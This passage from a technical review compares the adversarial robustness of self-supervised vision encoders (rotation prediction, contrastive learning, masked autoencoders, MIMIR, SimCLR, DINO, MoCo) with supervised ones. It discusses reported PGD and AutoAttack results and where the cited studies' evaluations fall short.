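| Rotation on perturbed images, attack uses both losses | 84.61% | 68.61% | 48.11% | 38.76% |

Predicting rotations on clean images improved accuracy at small test budgets but lowered it slightly once the test budget reached the training budget. The effect was larger under the ℓ2 norm with a training budget of 0.5, where clean accuracy rose from 88.98% to 90.57%. Robust accuracy fell from 64.46% to 62.17% at a test budget of 0.5 and from 34.05% to 28.80% at a budget of 1. Anyone who tested only at small budgets would conclude that the rotation task made the network more robust.

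This effect grew with the weight of the rotation loss. In a series of ℓ2 experiments, a larger weight raised accuracy further on clean and slightly perturbed images but lowered it further on strongly perturbed ones. A likely reason is that a rotation loss on clean images rewards learning non-robust clues to orientation, and a larger weight increases that reward.

When the attack included the rotation loss, robust accuracy rose by 3.4 points at 8/255 and by 4.2 points at 10/255, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Kucer and colleagues compare this to training against several attackers at once, since the network has to withstand perturbations aimed at two different tasks. The benefit was not specific to rotation, since the network still reached 47.57% at 8/255, only half a point less, when the jigsaw task replaced rotation. This also weakens the argument about shape, because a network may be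 able to rearrange tiles by matching edges and textures across the cuts.

These results mostly agree with the main finding of Hendrycks and colleagues. In both studies, adding rotation prediction to the loss and the attack improved robust accuracy, and the improvement grew with the test budget. The gains at 8/255 were 3.4 and 5.6 points, but the studies used different networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also used all four rotations of every image, while Kucer and colleagues used one at random.

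The two papers disagree most clearly about the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their model performed about as well when they retrained it with an attack on the classification loss alone, so they credited the rotation loss itself. Kucer and colleagues got only 1.1 points from the version closest to this, about a third of the full gain. Neither paper reports the spread over repeated runs, but Kucer and colleagues give two results for ordinary adversarial training with the same recipe, 44.69% and 44.01%, so a gain of 1.1 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. Including the rotation loss in the attack is the safer choice, since it did no harm in either experiment at the usual budget.

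The two teams that tried adversarial pre-training disagree more. In Kucer and colleagues' experiments, pre-training with ℓ∞ attacks followed by ordinary adversarial training gave 43.70%, no better than the 44.01% without pre-training. Pre-training with ℓ2 attacks gave 45.91%. Neither kind of pre-training helped when the later training already included the rotation task in its loss and attack. Chen and colleagues had gained about three points from pre-training with ℓ∞ attacks on rotations, but they used a larger network and a different fine-tuning schedule.

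Kucer and colleagues tested only with PGD. The version with the best result was trained on perturbations that only partly targeted the class, so testing it with AutoAttack would be especially useful.

### Contrastive pre-training takes over

Within a year, contrastive learning had replaced pretext tasks such as rotation as the leading method of robust pre-training. Contrastive learning trains a network to match the features of altered copies of an image, which is closer to a defender's goal than predicting an angle. If one of the alterations is an adversarial perturbation, the loss directly penalises features that change under attack.

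Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, built on SimCLR. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of an image. The contrastive loss $\ell$ is low when their features agree with each other more than with the features of other images. PGD finds perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that increase this loss, and the encoder then minimises

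$$\ell(x_1, x_2) + \ell(x_1+\delta_1,\, x_2+\delta_2)$$

This stage uses no labels. The two terms share all convolutional weights but have separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature by its average and spread. Clean and perturbed images produce features with very different statistics, and a single set of normalisation parameters fits neither well. Using two sets instead of one raised the final network's robust accuracy from 40.10% to 52.82%.

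After pre-training, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The table compares different starting points, again under PGD at 8/255.

| Pre-training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90% | 49.36% |
| Selfie, adversarial | 80.05% | 49.83% |
| SimCLR on clean pairs | 81.57% | 49.97% |
| Contrastive, both copies perturbed | 78.68% | 50.12% |
| Contrastive, one copy perturbed | 80.82% | 52.11% |
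| Contrastive, one clean pair and one perturbed pair | 82.19% | 52.82% |

The best version beat Chen and colleagues' method with Selfie pre-training alone by 2.99 points of robust accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues did not fine-tune a rotation network or the three-network average in the same way. Contrastive learning on clean pairs added only 0.61 points over no pre-training, so most of the improvement came from the attacks. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that clean pre-training on pretext tasks worked as well as adversarial pre-training.

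Selfie also helped much less here, adding only 0.47 points compared with 3.83 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. Fine-tuning with TRADES may leave less to improve, as it did when Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation. The stopping point may matter too. Chen and colleagues selected networks by clean accuracy, and their network without pre-training had trained for twice as many epochs as most of the others. Jiang and colleagues selected by robust accuracy, which fell by a point when fine-tuning went on too long. Some of the gain that Chen and colleagues attributed to pre-training may therefore have come from stopping earlier.

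The gain from contrastive pre-training also shrank with a larger network. On a 34-layer Wide ResNet, pre-training raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.72%. It took 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack, which is a lot of computation for 1.3 points when every image already has a label.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the frozen encoder with a linear probe. A probe trained on clean images reached 79.76% clean and 30.31% robust accuracy. Training the probe adversarially raised robust accuracy to 44.22% and lowered clean accuracy to 74.22%. Although the encoder learned its features without labels, the adversarially trained probe came within about five points of the robust accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from scratch.

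Robustness depended on which set of batch normalisation the encoder used. With the same convolutional weights and the set for clean images, clean accuracy rose to 91.02%, but robust accuracy was 0.20%. Adversarial training of the probe raised robust accuracy only to 0.28%, because a linear probe cannot make up for an encoder whose features move too far under attack.

Because frozen and fine-tuned encoders give such different results, the benchmark RobustSSL evaluates them separately. It has three tests: training only the classifier on clean images, training only the classifier adversarially, and training the whole network adversarially. RobustSSL measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, while Jiang and colleagues used PGD, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

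Label-free pre-training helped most when few labels were available. In that setting, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned each network on the labelled images, used it to guess the labels of the rest, and then trained adversarially on all the images. They compared contrastive pre-training with Selfie and with UAT++, an earlier method that also trains adversarially on guessed labels but has no pre-training.

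| Method | Clean, 10% of labels | Robust, 10% | Clean, 1% of labels | Robust, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 70.79% | 50.43% | 41.88% | 30.46% |
| Selfie pre-training | 72.16% | 50.37% | 53.54% | 37.75% |
| Contrastive pre-training | 76.66% | 51.09% | 75.66% | 50.67% |

With 10% of the labels, the three methods were almost equally robust. With 1%, or about 500 labelled images, contrastive pre-training kept nearly all its robust accuracy while the other two lost between 12 and 20 points. The difference probably comes from the accuracy of the guessed labels used in the later adversarial training. With 1% of the true labels, 86.73% of the guesses were correct after contrastive pre-training, compared with 46.75% after Selfie and 37.67% without pre-training. Much of contrastive pre-training's advantage in this setting may therefore come from recognizing objects better.

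## Masked autoencoders and the choice of what to reconstruct

Masked autoencoders (MAEs) revived interest in reconstruction while contrastive learning was becoming the dominant approach to robust pre-training. An MAE hides most of an image and learns to restore the hidden part. Its features give high accuracy and tolerate blur and missing patches well, but they are not robust to adversarial perturbations. They seem somewhat easier to attack when the model predicts raw pixels rather than a more abstract description of the image, though this choice has a small effect compared with adversarial training.

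### Restoring what the encoder never sees

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into patches and hid about 75% of them at random. A typical photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, of which 49 stay visible. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that turns each patch into a vector and lets every vector draw on information from the others. It receives only the visible patches. A much smaller decoder then takes their vectors, together with a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. If $V$ is the set of visible patches and $M$ the set of hidden ones, the loss is

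$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \|g(f(x_V))_i - x_i\|_2^2$$

After this stage the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder receives whole images.

Unlike a plain autoencoder, an MAE does not need a short code, because it cannot copy pixels that are missing from its input. In the common ViT-Base size, the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values of a patch become a vector of 768 numbers, so there is no compression. The task is difficult because the model has to infer the missing parts, such as a dog's legs from its head and back.

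Processing only a quarter of the patches also made training at least three times faster. After fine-tuning, He and colleagues' largest model reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, the best result at the time among methods that used only the standard ImageNet training set. But like the plain reconstruction error, the loss has no term for perturbed images.

### Blur, occlusion and attack

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, tested a fine-tuned ViT-Base MAE on damaged images from ten ImageNet classes, 50 per class. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and 80.8% under the strongest. They also used the network's attention to estimate which patches contributed most to its prediction, and hid those patches. Accuracy stayed high with half the patches hidden and was 60.8% with 90% hidden.

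The features also changed little. Under the strongest blur, the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean and blurred images was 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. The average was about 0.92 for images the network still classified correctly and 0.29 for the others.

Hiding patches is close to the network's pre-training task, so its tolerance of occlusion is not surprising. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run the same tests on a supervised network, so the figures do not show that masked pre-training causes this tolerance. They also did not test adversarial perturbations.

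Stability under blur is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, because blur is not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. Define the margin as the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and let $v$ be its gradient with respect to the image's $n$ = 150,528 colour values. Randomly raising or lowering each value by ε typically changes the margin by about $\varepsilon\|v\|_2$. An attacker who chooses whether to raise or lower each value can reduce the margin by about $\varepsilon\|v\|_1$, which can be up to $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as much. Blur does not change the values randomly, but it is not chosen to align with $v$ either.

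The strongest blur changed the colour values by about 25/255 in root mean square. In a separate experiment, PGD reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned MAE of the same size to 1.9% without changing any value by more than 1/255. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, found the same contrast between blur and attack in a single network, DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. With a classifier on top, it had 96.3% accuracy on clean photographs, 94.5% under heavy blur and 0% under attack.

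### Pixels or tokens

The PGD figure of 1.9% comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which compares an MAE with BEiT and PeCo. BEiT and PeCo also hide patches, but they predict tokens instead of pixels. Tokens are entries in a fixed list of visual patterns, and a separate network, called a tokenizer, first assigns one to each patch. PeCo's tokenizer also learns to preserve perceptual similarity, so its tokens should reflect content more than exact pixel values.

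All the networks were ViT-Base, and Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained ones for 100 epochs on labelled ImageNet images, without attacks. The comparison also included a supervised network and MoCo v3, a contrastive method.

| Training | Prediction target | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | class | 81.8% | 26.2% | 8.8% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
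| MoCo v3 | matching features | 83.1% | 32.1% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | tokens | 83.2% | 25.0% | 6.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | perceptual tokens | 84.5% | 31.2% | 13.1% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| MAE | pixels | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The MAE did worst in every attack column except the last, where it tied with BEiT. But these budgets are very small compared with the 4/255 that experiments on ImageNet usually allow. AutoAttack left every network with almost no accuracy at 1/255. Under AutoAttack at 0.5/255, the gap between the MAE and the supervised network shrank from 11.9 points to 4.5, and PeCo fell slightly below BEiT. Neither token method was more robust than the supervised network under AutoAttack.

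Huang and colleagues attribute the MAE's weakness to the image frequencies it relies on. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine texture and noise. To predict exact pixels, a network has to learn fine detail that matters little for recognising the object. Adversarial perturbations consist largely of medium and high frequencies, and when the researchers filtered these frequencies out of clean images, the MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. Its gradients were also larger at those frequencies.

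Blur removes high frequencies too, so the MAE that Shrivastava and colleagues tested may tolerate blur less well than a similar network trained another way. This account fits their finding that accuracy fell faster under noise, which adds high frequencies, than under most other kinds of damage.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the target, because BEiT usually hides a smaller share of the patches than an MAE does, and its encoder receives placeholders for the hidden patches. Huang and colleagues isolated it better in a second experiment, where they kept the MAE's pixel loss and added a perceptual loss, which compares the restored and original images by their features in a small pre-trained transformer. At 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack, higher than for any network in the table. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

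This is good evidence that the target matters. It also suggests that predicting pixels is not harmful in itself, since the pixel loss kept its full weight. The weakness may come from predicting only pixels. If the small transformer was trained with labels, though, part of the benefit came from those labels.

The defence Huang and colleagues propose is less convincing. It sorts images into 1,000 clusters and adds a learned pattern, chosen by cluster, to each image's medium and high frequencies. Accuracy at 1/255 rose to 69.3% under PGD but only to 15.9% under AutoAttack. Attackers cannot differentiate through the choice of cluster, so the researchers also tested a differentiable version, whose accuracy was 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. They conclude that the defence does not rely on obscured gradients, but the large gap between the two attacks suggests that PGD missed many adversarial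 perturbations.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Fine-tuning is another possible cause of the MAE's weakness. Huang and colleagues found that attacks moved its features more than those of BEiT and PeCo, but only in the last three layers. They suggest that fine-tuning changes these layers most because predicting pixels is less like classification than predicting tokens is. MAE recipes also often use higher learning rates for the pre-trained layers. Testing a frozen encoder removes this possible cause.

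Pulfer and colleagues ran such a test with an attack that ignores the classifier. If μ is the average feature vector over a set of images, the attack minimises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta) - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big)$$

so that the features point as far away as possible from their original direction. Subtracting μ matters because the features of some encoders all lie far from zero in a similar direction, which makes even unrelated images look alike. The attack ran for 50 steps, and the average change was about 2.5/255 in root mean square.

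The researchers trained linear classifiers on frozen ViT-Base encoders and tested them on Imagenette. The attack reduced the MAE's accuracy from 71.5% to 6.2%. DINO, which matches the features of different views of an image, fell from 85.0% to 5.4%, and its successor DINOv2 fell from 90.5% to 0.2%. MSN, which hides patches but matches features instead of restoring pixels, fell from 85.8% to 9.9%.

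The MAE was therefore fragile before labels had changed its encoder, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause. The ranking is less informative, because all four encoders had lost nearly all their accuracy at this attack budget. Attacking the classifier itself also reversed the order of the MAE and MSN, which kept 5.9% and 5.1% accuracy respectively. Tests at smaller budgets would show whether the pixel target hurts frozen features as it seemed to hurt fine-tuned ones.

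Full fine-tuning changes which perturbations work. When Pulfer and colleagues applied perturbations computed for the original MAE to a fully fine-tuned copy, the copy still had 87.3% accuracy. A copy fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the network, had 15.6%. The fully fine-tuned copy was not necessarily robust, since these perturbations were computed for the original model.

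The large frozen transformer behind the autoencoders of Liu and colleagues was also an MAE, and on its own it had almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. They tried to get robustness from such features on an easier task, telling aeroplanes from cars, at a budget of 8/255. With a linear layer trained on attacked images, the frozen encoder kept 65.76% accuracy under PGD but only 45.28% under a version of AutoAttack, which is worse than random guessing. When they adversarially fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 96.41%. Apparently, the linear layer could not extract enough stable information from the frozen features.

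### Noise instead of masks

*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the masking itself matters. It kept the MAE's architecture and pixel target but replaced the masks with strong Gaussian noise, so the network learned to remove noise from the whole image. This method is called noisy image modelling. The noise level σ varied from image to image because networks trained at one level were poor at removing noise at other levels. It averaged 75 on the 0–255 scale.

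They used the pre-trained networks in two ways. First, they fine-tuned the encoder on clean images and discarded the decoder, as is usual. Second, they kept both parts as a filter, like the plain autoencoders that earlier researchers placed before classifiers. The filter adds fresh noise to each image, removes it, and passes the result to a separately fine-tuned classifier. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-Base networks at a budget of 4/255.

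| Pre-training | Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | none | 83.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Noise | none | 82.58% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| MAE | hide 75% and restore | 44.96% | 11.58% | 2.58% |
| Noise | add noise of σ = 70 and remove it | 78.68% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Noise | add noise of σ = 140 and remove it | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |
| None | adversarial training | 56.97% | 24.25% | 19.50% |
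| MAE | adversarial training | 69.67% | 39.65% | 34.56% |
| Noise | adversarial training | 69.28% | 39.97% | 34.84% |

Without a defence, replacing masks with noise made almost no difference to robustness. You et al. argue that their loss makes the encoder's features invariant to noise, but invariance to random noise did not protect the fine-tuned encoder. The two kinds of pre-training were also about equally useful as a starting point for adversarial training.

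The filter worked much better with noise than with masks, partly because an image with 75% of its patches hidden is hard to restore accurately. You et al. expected the noise to overwhelm the perturbation, since at σ = 140 it is 35 times as large, but the attack still halved accuracy. A much smaller coordinated change can still alter the prediction because random noise does not push consistently towards a wrong class.

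The filter was about as robust as adversarial training, and users can trade accuracy against robustness at test time by changing σ. But the adversarial training lasted only 20 epochs, and You and colleagues acknowledge that longer training recipes do considerably better. Because the filter is random, they used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, which averages gradients over several noise draws but omits the gradient-free Square attack. An attack that bypasses the filter when computing gradients would be another useful check.

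### Adding attacks to masked pre-training

*MIMIR* combines masked reconstruction with adversarial training. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, first perturb the visible patches in one gradient step that increases the reconstruction error. The encoder receives the perturbed patches, but the decoder must restore the clean image. The loss is

$$\|x - g(f(x+\delta))\|_2^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

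where $z$ is the encoder's output and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Exact values are hard to compute, so the researchers use a simpler measure of statistical dependence. They reason that reconstruction forces the features to keep information about the clean image, so the penalty should mainly remove information about δ. One version of their argument assumes that δ is independent of the image. That can hold for a single perturbation applied to every image, but here the attack computes a new one each time.

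The second stage is adversarial fine-tuning with labels. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ViT-Base network reached 54.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.32% on clean images, compared with 50.30% and 74.10% for an earlier recipe with equally long fine-tuning. An experiment on the smaller ViT-Small shows where the robustness came from. The first four rows of the table are for networks fine-tuned for 100 epochs with one-step attacks.

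| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | one-step attacks | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Supervised, clean | one-step attacks | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| MAE, clean | one-step attacks | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| *MIMIR* | one-step attacks | 71.02% | 37.22% |
| *MIMIR* | stronger two-step attacks | 68.78% | 42.86% |
| *MIMIR* | stronger two-step attacks, 300 epochs | 71.00% | 46.10% |

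Ordinary MAE pre-training accounted for 4.2 points of the 14.7-point gain, adding the attacks and the penalty to pre-training accounted for 1.6, and stronger and longer fine-tuning accounted for 8.9. MAE pre-training also gave more robustness than supervised pre-training, whereas Huang and colleagues found the opposite after clean fine-tuning. Features that are easy to attack can evidently still be a good starting point for adversarial training.

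Clean fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial pre-training. After only five epochs on clean ImageNet images, the network had 0.20% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary MAE. Huang and colleagues had similarly used attacks in MAE pre-training followed by clean fine-tuning, and their model had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack even at a perturbation size of 1/255.

The AutoAttack results are better evidence against gradient masking than the smooth loss plots that Xu and colleagues offer. Those plots show how the loss changes with the network's weights, whereas gradient masking concerns changes to the pixels.

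Much of the benefit may be specific to plain vision transformers. Unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in preference for combining nearby pixels, and they are difficult to train adversarially from scratch. On CIFAR-10, *MIMIR* pre-training raised a ViT-Small's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.17% to 53.18%. Chen and colleagues gained only a few points from pre-training a ResNet, though they measured accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, *MIMIR* left robust accuracy within 0.3 points of earlier results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. However, the Swin networks needed only a third to a half as many epochs of fine-tuning.

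## Modern self-supervised encoders against a supervised one on ImageNet

Many of the leading label-free methods since 2020 train an encoder to give similar features to two altered views of the same photograph, rather than to rebuild images or predict rotations. In a 2025 comparison on ImageNet, four of seven such encoders withstood small attacks better than a supervised network, and the other three did worse. When the attacker could change each pixel value by about 1/255, all eight networks lost nearly all their accuracy.

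### Two views of one photograph

An encoder could reach this goal trivially by giving every photograph the same features, which researchers call collapse. The methods differ mainly in how they prevent it. SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive, so they also push the features of different photographs apart. If $u$ and $u'$ are the features of the two views, scaled to length 1, and $u_k$ are the features of other photographs, the loss is

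$$-\log \frac{e^{u\cdot u'/\tau}}{e^{u\cdot u'/\tau} + \sum_k e^{u\cdot u_k/\tau}}$$

The loss is low when $u$ points in nearly the same direction as $u'$ and away from every $u_k$. A small temperature τ gives the most weight to the other photographs whose features are closest to $u$.

BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, without comparing different photographs. SwAV trains the encoder to place both views of a photograph in the same cluster. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlations between the coordinates of the feature vector so that each coordinate carries different information.

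All of these losses, unlike plain reconstruction, reward features that stay stable under random crops and colour shifts. That stability might also give some robustness to attacks.

### Thirty-four attacks on eight networks

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven downloaded self-supervised encoders with the standard supervised network from the PyTorch library. All eight are ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet, a linear probe classifies images using the features from each frozen self-supervised encoder.

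The researchers ran 18 attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image and 16 that produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image. In the table, the drop is the share of clean accuracy that a network loses, averaged over all 34 attacks. The last column gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the smaller of two budgets.

| Encoder | Clean | Per-image attacks, average | Universal attacks, average | Drop, all attacks | PGD, smaller budget |
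|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 46% | 42.4% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 48% | 39.6% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 48% | 42.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 49% | 42.4% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 53% | 26.6% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 55% | 25.7% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 55% | 35.3% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 57% | 26.5% |

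The paper concludes that the self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust than the supervised one, but its averages do not show a consistent advantage. Under attack, SwAV's accuracy dropped more than the supervised network's, and DINO's dropped by the same amount. SimCLR's dropped slightly less, but its clean accuracy was lower, and so was its accuracy under attack, at 32.1% compared with 34.5% for the supervised network. On the per-image attacks alone, DINO, SimCLR and SwAV all did worse than the supervised network.

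Two of the seven label-free encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, may be the same model. On two of the paper's smaller datasets, flowers and pets, they have identical clean accuracy to two decimals and identical accuracy under both versions of FGSM, which involves no randomness. Their accuracy differs slightly under attacks with a random element. Two separately trained encoders are unlikely to match so exactly, so both sets of results probably come from the same weights. If so, one of the four good results is counted twice.

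### What the average hides

The average gives every attack equal weight, however weak it is. Six of the 18 per-image attacks left the supervised network with more than half of the test images correct, and those six account for 69% of its average score. One of them changes a single pixel and lowered its accuracy by only 2.9 points. Another, TAP, is designed to produce perturbations that also work on other networks. It lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 7 points and each label-free encoder's by at most 1.5, so it widened the gap between them even though it did little damage to any.

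By contrast, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.2% or less, and a variant that also keeps the sum of the pixel changes small reduced it to 0%. Neither attack has a fixed limit on perturbation size, and the tables don't report how large the perturbations were. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails, so all eight networks would score zero here by that rule.

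The paper gives the two ℓ∞ budgets for PGD as 0.25 and 1 without units. They are almost certainly in steps of 1/255, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the photograph with any other. At 0.25/255, MoCoV3, BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg had between 39.6% and 42.4% accuracy, the supervised network had 35.3%, and the remaining three had about 26%. At 1/255, no network had more than 1.5%.

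The same four encoders also did better than the supervised network, and the same three did worse, at the larger ℓ∞ budget and under an ℓ2 version of PGD. This agreement is better evidence of a real difference than the average over 34 attacks, but the difference exists only at budgets well below the usual 4/255.

### A single-step attack that overshoots

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking. Çağatan and colleagues also put linear probes on the frozen encoders for CIFAR-10. Under FGSM at the smaller budget, the supervised encoder had the highest accuracy, 42.8%, while the others ranged from 19.4% for SwAV to 37.9% for SimCLR. At the larger budget, the supervised encoder came last with 29.7%, while the others had between 47.5% and 59.9%.

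The label-free encoders therefore did better against the larger attack. Barlow Twins' accuracy, for example, rose from 33.0% to 53.8%. A larger budget cannot make the best possible attack weaker, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. FGSM always takes one full-size step, so it probably overshot the region where the classifier would make a mistake. PGD at the same budget reduced every encoder's accuracy to 0.03% or less.

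Even so, the average includes the failed attack, and the supervised encoder ranks fourth of eight against per-image attacks on CIFAR-10. It would rank first if that attack were excluded, with 31.9% compared with 31.7% for MoCoV3.

The researchers also used FGSM to investigate whether the weakness lies in the encoder or in the classifier on top. Let $f$ be the features of a clean image and $l$ its class scores, and let $f'$ and $l'$ be the same quantities under attack. Their direction ratio is

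$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(l, l')\big)}{\text{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(f, f')\big)}$$

A high $D$ means that the attack turns the class scores much further than it turns the features. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a $D$ of 3.1 and a drop of 79%, while SimCLR had 1.5 and 58%. A second ratio compares the distances that scores and features move. Together, the two ratios explained between 56% and 85% of the variation in the drop among frozen encoders, but with only eight networks, two unrelated quantities would explain about 29% on average. The second ratio also changes when all the features are doubled and the probe's weights are halved, even though every prediction stays the same.

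### Other datasets and other tasks

Among nine smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 is the most favourable to the supervised encoder. The table shows accuracy on four of them, again with linear probes and PGD at the smaller budget. It omits VICReg, whose results are almost the same as those of Barlow Twins.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 (objects) | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 35.2% | 79.4% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
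| Barlow Twins | 34.8% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| BYOL | 29.2% | 75.2% | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| DINO | 22.3% | 65.6% | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| SimCLR | 23.5% | 64.9% | 50.5% | 46.8% |
| SwAV | 21.0% | 62.0% | 46.7% | 43.0% |
| Supervised | 36.9% | 59.0% | 37.0% | 52.2% |

The supervised encoder was the least robust of the eight encoders on five of the nine datasets. On flowers, it and SimCLR both had 90.6% clean accuracy, but under attack SimCLR had 50.5% and the supervised encoder 37.0%. A supervised encoder learns to separate the ImageNet classes, so it may discard details that distinguish one flower from another. The probe would then have to rely on small differences between features, which an attack can easily reverse. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results on cars and aircraft, where the supervised encoder had much lower clean accuracy than most of the others.

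Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on each dataset. With frozen encoders, the average drop over all attacks ranged from 51% for MoCoV3 to 60% for SwAV and the supervised encoder. After fine-tuning, it ranged from 42% to 48%, with the supervised encoder in the middle at 46%. Among the fine-tuned encoders, only MoCoV3 and BYOL were more accurate than the supervised one against per-image attacks.

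For per-image attacks, the rank correlation between an encoder's drop on ImageNet and its average drop on the smaller datasets was 0.79 with frozen encoders but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was 0.83 with frozen encoders and 0.88 after fine-tuning. The researchers infer that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses that fine-tuning leaves in place, but eight networks are very few to support that conclusion. The supplement also prints the same per-image figures for all nine fine-tuned datasets, evidently by mistake, so readers can't check the averages attack by attack.

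A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and its score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. On Pascal VOC photographs, with frozen encoders, the score fell by 78% for the supervised encoder and by 73% to 76% for the self-supervised ones. On Cityscapes street scenes, the supervised encoder's 74% drop was among the smallest.

Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly target the segmentation layers and not the encoder. A simpler explanation may be that only four of the seven attacks on Pascal VOC could reveal a difference, because two left every network with a score below 1% and another hardly affected any of them. The supervised encoder came last under each of those four attacks, though by small margins, and it also had the lowest clean score.

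Object detection gave no clear ranking either. On photographs of pedestrians, with frozen encoders, the supervised encoder had a drop of 79%, within the 75% to 85% range of the self-supervised encoders. On the larger COCO dataset, the supervised encoder had the largest drop, at 67% compared with 50% to 60% for the others.

### Projection and prediction heads

Most two-view methods place a small network, called a projection head, between the encoder and the loss, and discard it after training. Some add a prediction head, which is trained to predict the output for one view from the output for the other. MoCo added these parts across its three versions, so Çağatan and colleagues compared the versions on ImageNet.

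| Version | Main changes | Clean | Drop, per-image attacks | Drop, universal attacks | Drop, all attacks | PGD, smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV1 | starting point | 60.6% | 66% | 77% | 71% | 17.9% |
| MoCoV2 | projection head, stronger augmentation | 67.7% | 64% | 39% | 52% | 24.0% |
| MoCoV3, 100 epochs | prediction head, larger batches, no stored features | 68.9% | 56% | 40% | 48% | 37.9% |
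| MoCoV3, 1,000 epochs | longer training | 74.6% | 54% | 36% | 46% | 42.4% |

The second version improved mainly against universal perturbations, and the researchers credit the projection head for this. The third improved mainly against per-image attacks, which they credit to the prediction head and the larger batches.

After 100 epochs, MoCoV3 had about the same clean accuracy as MoCoV2 but was much more robust under PGD, so neither higher clean accuracy nor very long training explains the difference. The prediction head could explain it, but MoCoV3 added it along with other changes, so its effect can't be isolated. A prediction head is not necessary for this robustness, since Barlow Twins reached the same accuracy under PGD without one.

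The researchers also suggest that a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights slowly follow those of the first, contributes to robustness. Their own results are evidence against this. MoCoV1 has a momentum encoder and was the least robust version of MoCo, DINO has one and did worst of the eight networks under PGD, and Barlow Twins has none.

### ResNet or vision transformer

DINO and MoCoV3 are also available as vision transformers, in a small version comparable in size to a ResNet-50 and a base version about four times as large. Averaged over all attacks, DINO's drop was 55% with the ResNet, 46% with the small transformer and 42% with the base one. MoCoV3's drop was smallest with the ResNet, at 46%, compared with 61% for the small transformer and 51% for the base one.

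Under PGD at the smaller budget, DINO was again more accurate with the small transformer (51.0%) than with the ResNet (25.7%). With MoCoV3, the small transformer was again less accurate than the ResNet (33.4% compared with 42.4%), but the base transformer was more accurate (45.1%). The base transformer therefore looks worse than the ResNet only because of the universal perturbations.

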